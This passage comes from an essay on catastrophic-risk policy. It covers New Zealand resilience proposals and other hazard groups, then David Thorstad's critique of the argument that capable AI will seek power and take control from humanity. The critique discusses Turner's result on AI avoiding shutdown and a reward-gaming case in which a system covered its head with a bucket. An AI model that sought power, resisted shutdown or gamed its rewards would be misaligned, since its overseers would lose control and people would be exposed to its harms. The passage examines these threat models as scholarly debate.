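In December 2025 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body, published a similarly mixed report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025). It covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and AI. The AI section covers only the use of AI in military decisions.

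The most detailed recent example of advice in which AI is a minor part comes from New Zealand, whose government published a draft briefing on long-term resilience to hazards in August 2025. Matt Boyd, who runs the charity Islands for the Future of Humanity, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health, responded in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (2025). They praised the draft for looking ahead but objected that it concentrated on familiar local disasters. They wanted it to include nuclear war, huge volcanic eruptions abroad, engineered pandemics, severe solar storms and failures of advanced AI.

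Their reasoning starts from New Zealand's location. The country might escape the direct effects of a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, but ships would stop bringing fertilizer, spare parts and fuel for farm machinery. Smoke from burning cities could also cool the climate and reduce harvests. A volcanic eruption or a collapse of the electricity grid could interrupt trade in much the same way, so one set of preparations would help against many dangers. The spread of AI is one entry in a list of 14 long-running global stresses that could set off or worsen a disaster.

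| Recommendation for New Zealand | Class |
|---|---|
| Assess global catastrophes as well as local hazards | Routine reform |
| Appoint a chief risk officer or a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Routine reform |
| Hold citizens' assemblies on how much resilience to pay for | Routine reform |
| Define basic needs in law and require their supply during a catastrophe | Routine reform if the duty falls on government, coercive regulation if it falls on private suppliers |
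| Set minimum fuel reserves for farming and transport | Coercive regulation if companies must hold them |
| Develop local biofuel, backup communications and transport between the islands | Routine reform |

Boyd and Wilson report that 56 to 63 per cent of New Zealanders in their own survey supported institutional reforms to manage such risks. This general support does not show that voters would accept the cost of storing fuel for a war that may never happen. AI is gaining attention even in this debate, and New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, in a 2025 briefing on the same draft, put it first among the risks it thought the government had underrated.

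Global Shield continues to make the all-hazards case internationally. According to *Global Shield*, its entry on the charity jobs website Idealist, the group seeks policies on every form of global catastrophic risk. In September 2024 it hosted a policy summit that members of Congress attended. According to *Jobe Solomon*, RUSI's profile of the group's director of NATO policy, it also wants to turn Article 3 of NATO's founding treaty into standards that allies can enforce. Under that article, members undertake to maintain their capacity to resist attack. Standards for stockpiles or backup power would mostly be routine reform, though governments might impose some of them on private companies.

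Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (Global Catastrophic Risks), a group in the Spanish-speaking world, set out to do research that English-speaking countries had dominated. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team*, said the group had limited money and would spend it first on food security during a nuclear winter, turning to its other two priorities only if donors gave more.

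Work on other hazards has therefore continued, but often on small budgets and with less political attention.

### Whether AI deserves the attention

David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that concern about AI has outrun the case for it. He examines what he calls the argument from power-seeking, one of the two main arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival. In outline, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so very capable AI systems will seek power and may take it from people permanently. Thorstad separates three claims that this reasoning runs together:

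1. Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably seek power.
3. They will seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The first claim does not establish the third. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with slightly wrong values, such as being too fond of people drinking green tea, would not necessarily want to rule the world either. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about humanity that they would accept its ruin to gain power.

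Supporters cite cases in which AI systems pursued the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such systems were very simple, while language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer instructed to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

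Thorstad also criticizes a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that, in a certain kind of model, most possible sets of goals favour keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. He imagines adding a huge network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where a system can count sheep forever but never leave. By the same counting, most systems would enter Dreamland, so developers would have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated system would instead recognize the trick, then counting possible goals reveals little about what real systems will do. Developers do not pick a system's goals at random from all possible goals.

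The point about counting is strong. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a system that can explain why an act is wrong may still do it if its training rewarded a different result. Thorstad also concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, which doesn't show that the danger is small.

Thorstad's criticism weakens the case for a ban on superintelligence, because that case depends heavily on the fear that nobody could control such a system. It has much less force against measures aimed at people who misuse AI. He describes SB 1047 as largely a response to hypothetical existential risks, but a criminal could use a perfectly obedient AI for the biological attacks and cyberattacks that the bill covered.

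Existential-risk organizations answer demands for a stronger argument by saying that governments should not wait for proof when the possible loss is so large. Scher and colleagues made this case for their draft treaty. Toby Ord's estimates, which put the risk from AI at about three times that from engineered pandemics, would justify giving AI the most attention. Thorstad could reply that such numbers are only as reliable as the arguments behind them. Nobody can check the estimates against past extinctions, so the two sides disagree largely about how much weight to give an uncertain estimate.

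Thorstad thinks doubts about AI make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. But an organization can work on AI without thinking it is the greatest danger. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says it draws on effective altruism's focus on important, neglected and tractable problems. Climate change already has a treaty, annual summits and thousands of campaigners, so twenty more policy experts may achieve less there than in AI regulation, where the rules are still new.

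The argument for choosing AI because others neglected it was more persuasive when few people worked on AI policy. By the same standard, nuclear diplomacy now looks neglected. Founders Pledge describes unofficial talks between rival governments as among the most underfunded work in the field. An organization that chose AI in 2015 because others ignored it has some reason to reconsider in 2026, unless it thinks the danger from AI has grown faster than the attention it gets.

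Some policies reduce risks from both AI and older threats, so organizations don't have to choose between them. DNA screening would help if a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, and better safeguards on nuclear weapons would help if AI caused a false warning of an attack. Preparations for volcanic eruptions and solar storms have no such connection to AI. If organizations and donors concentrate on AI, few people outside groups like Boyd and Wilson's will ask a government to store enough diesel to harvest crops without imported fuel.
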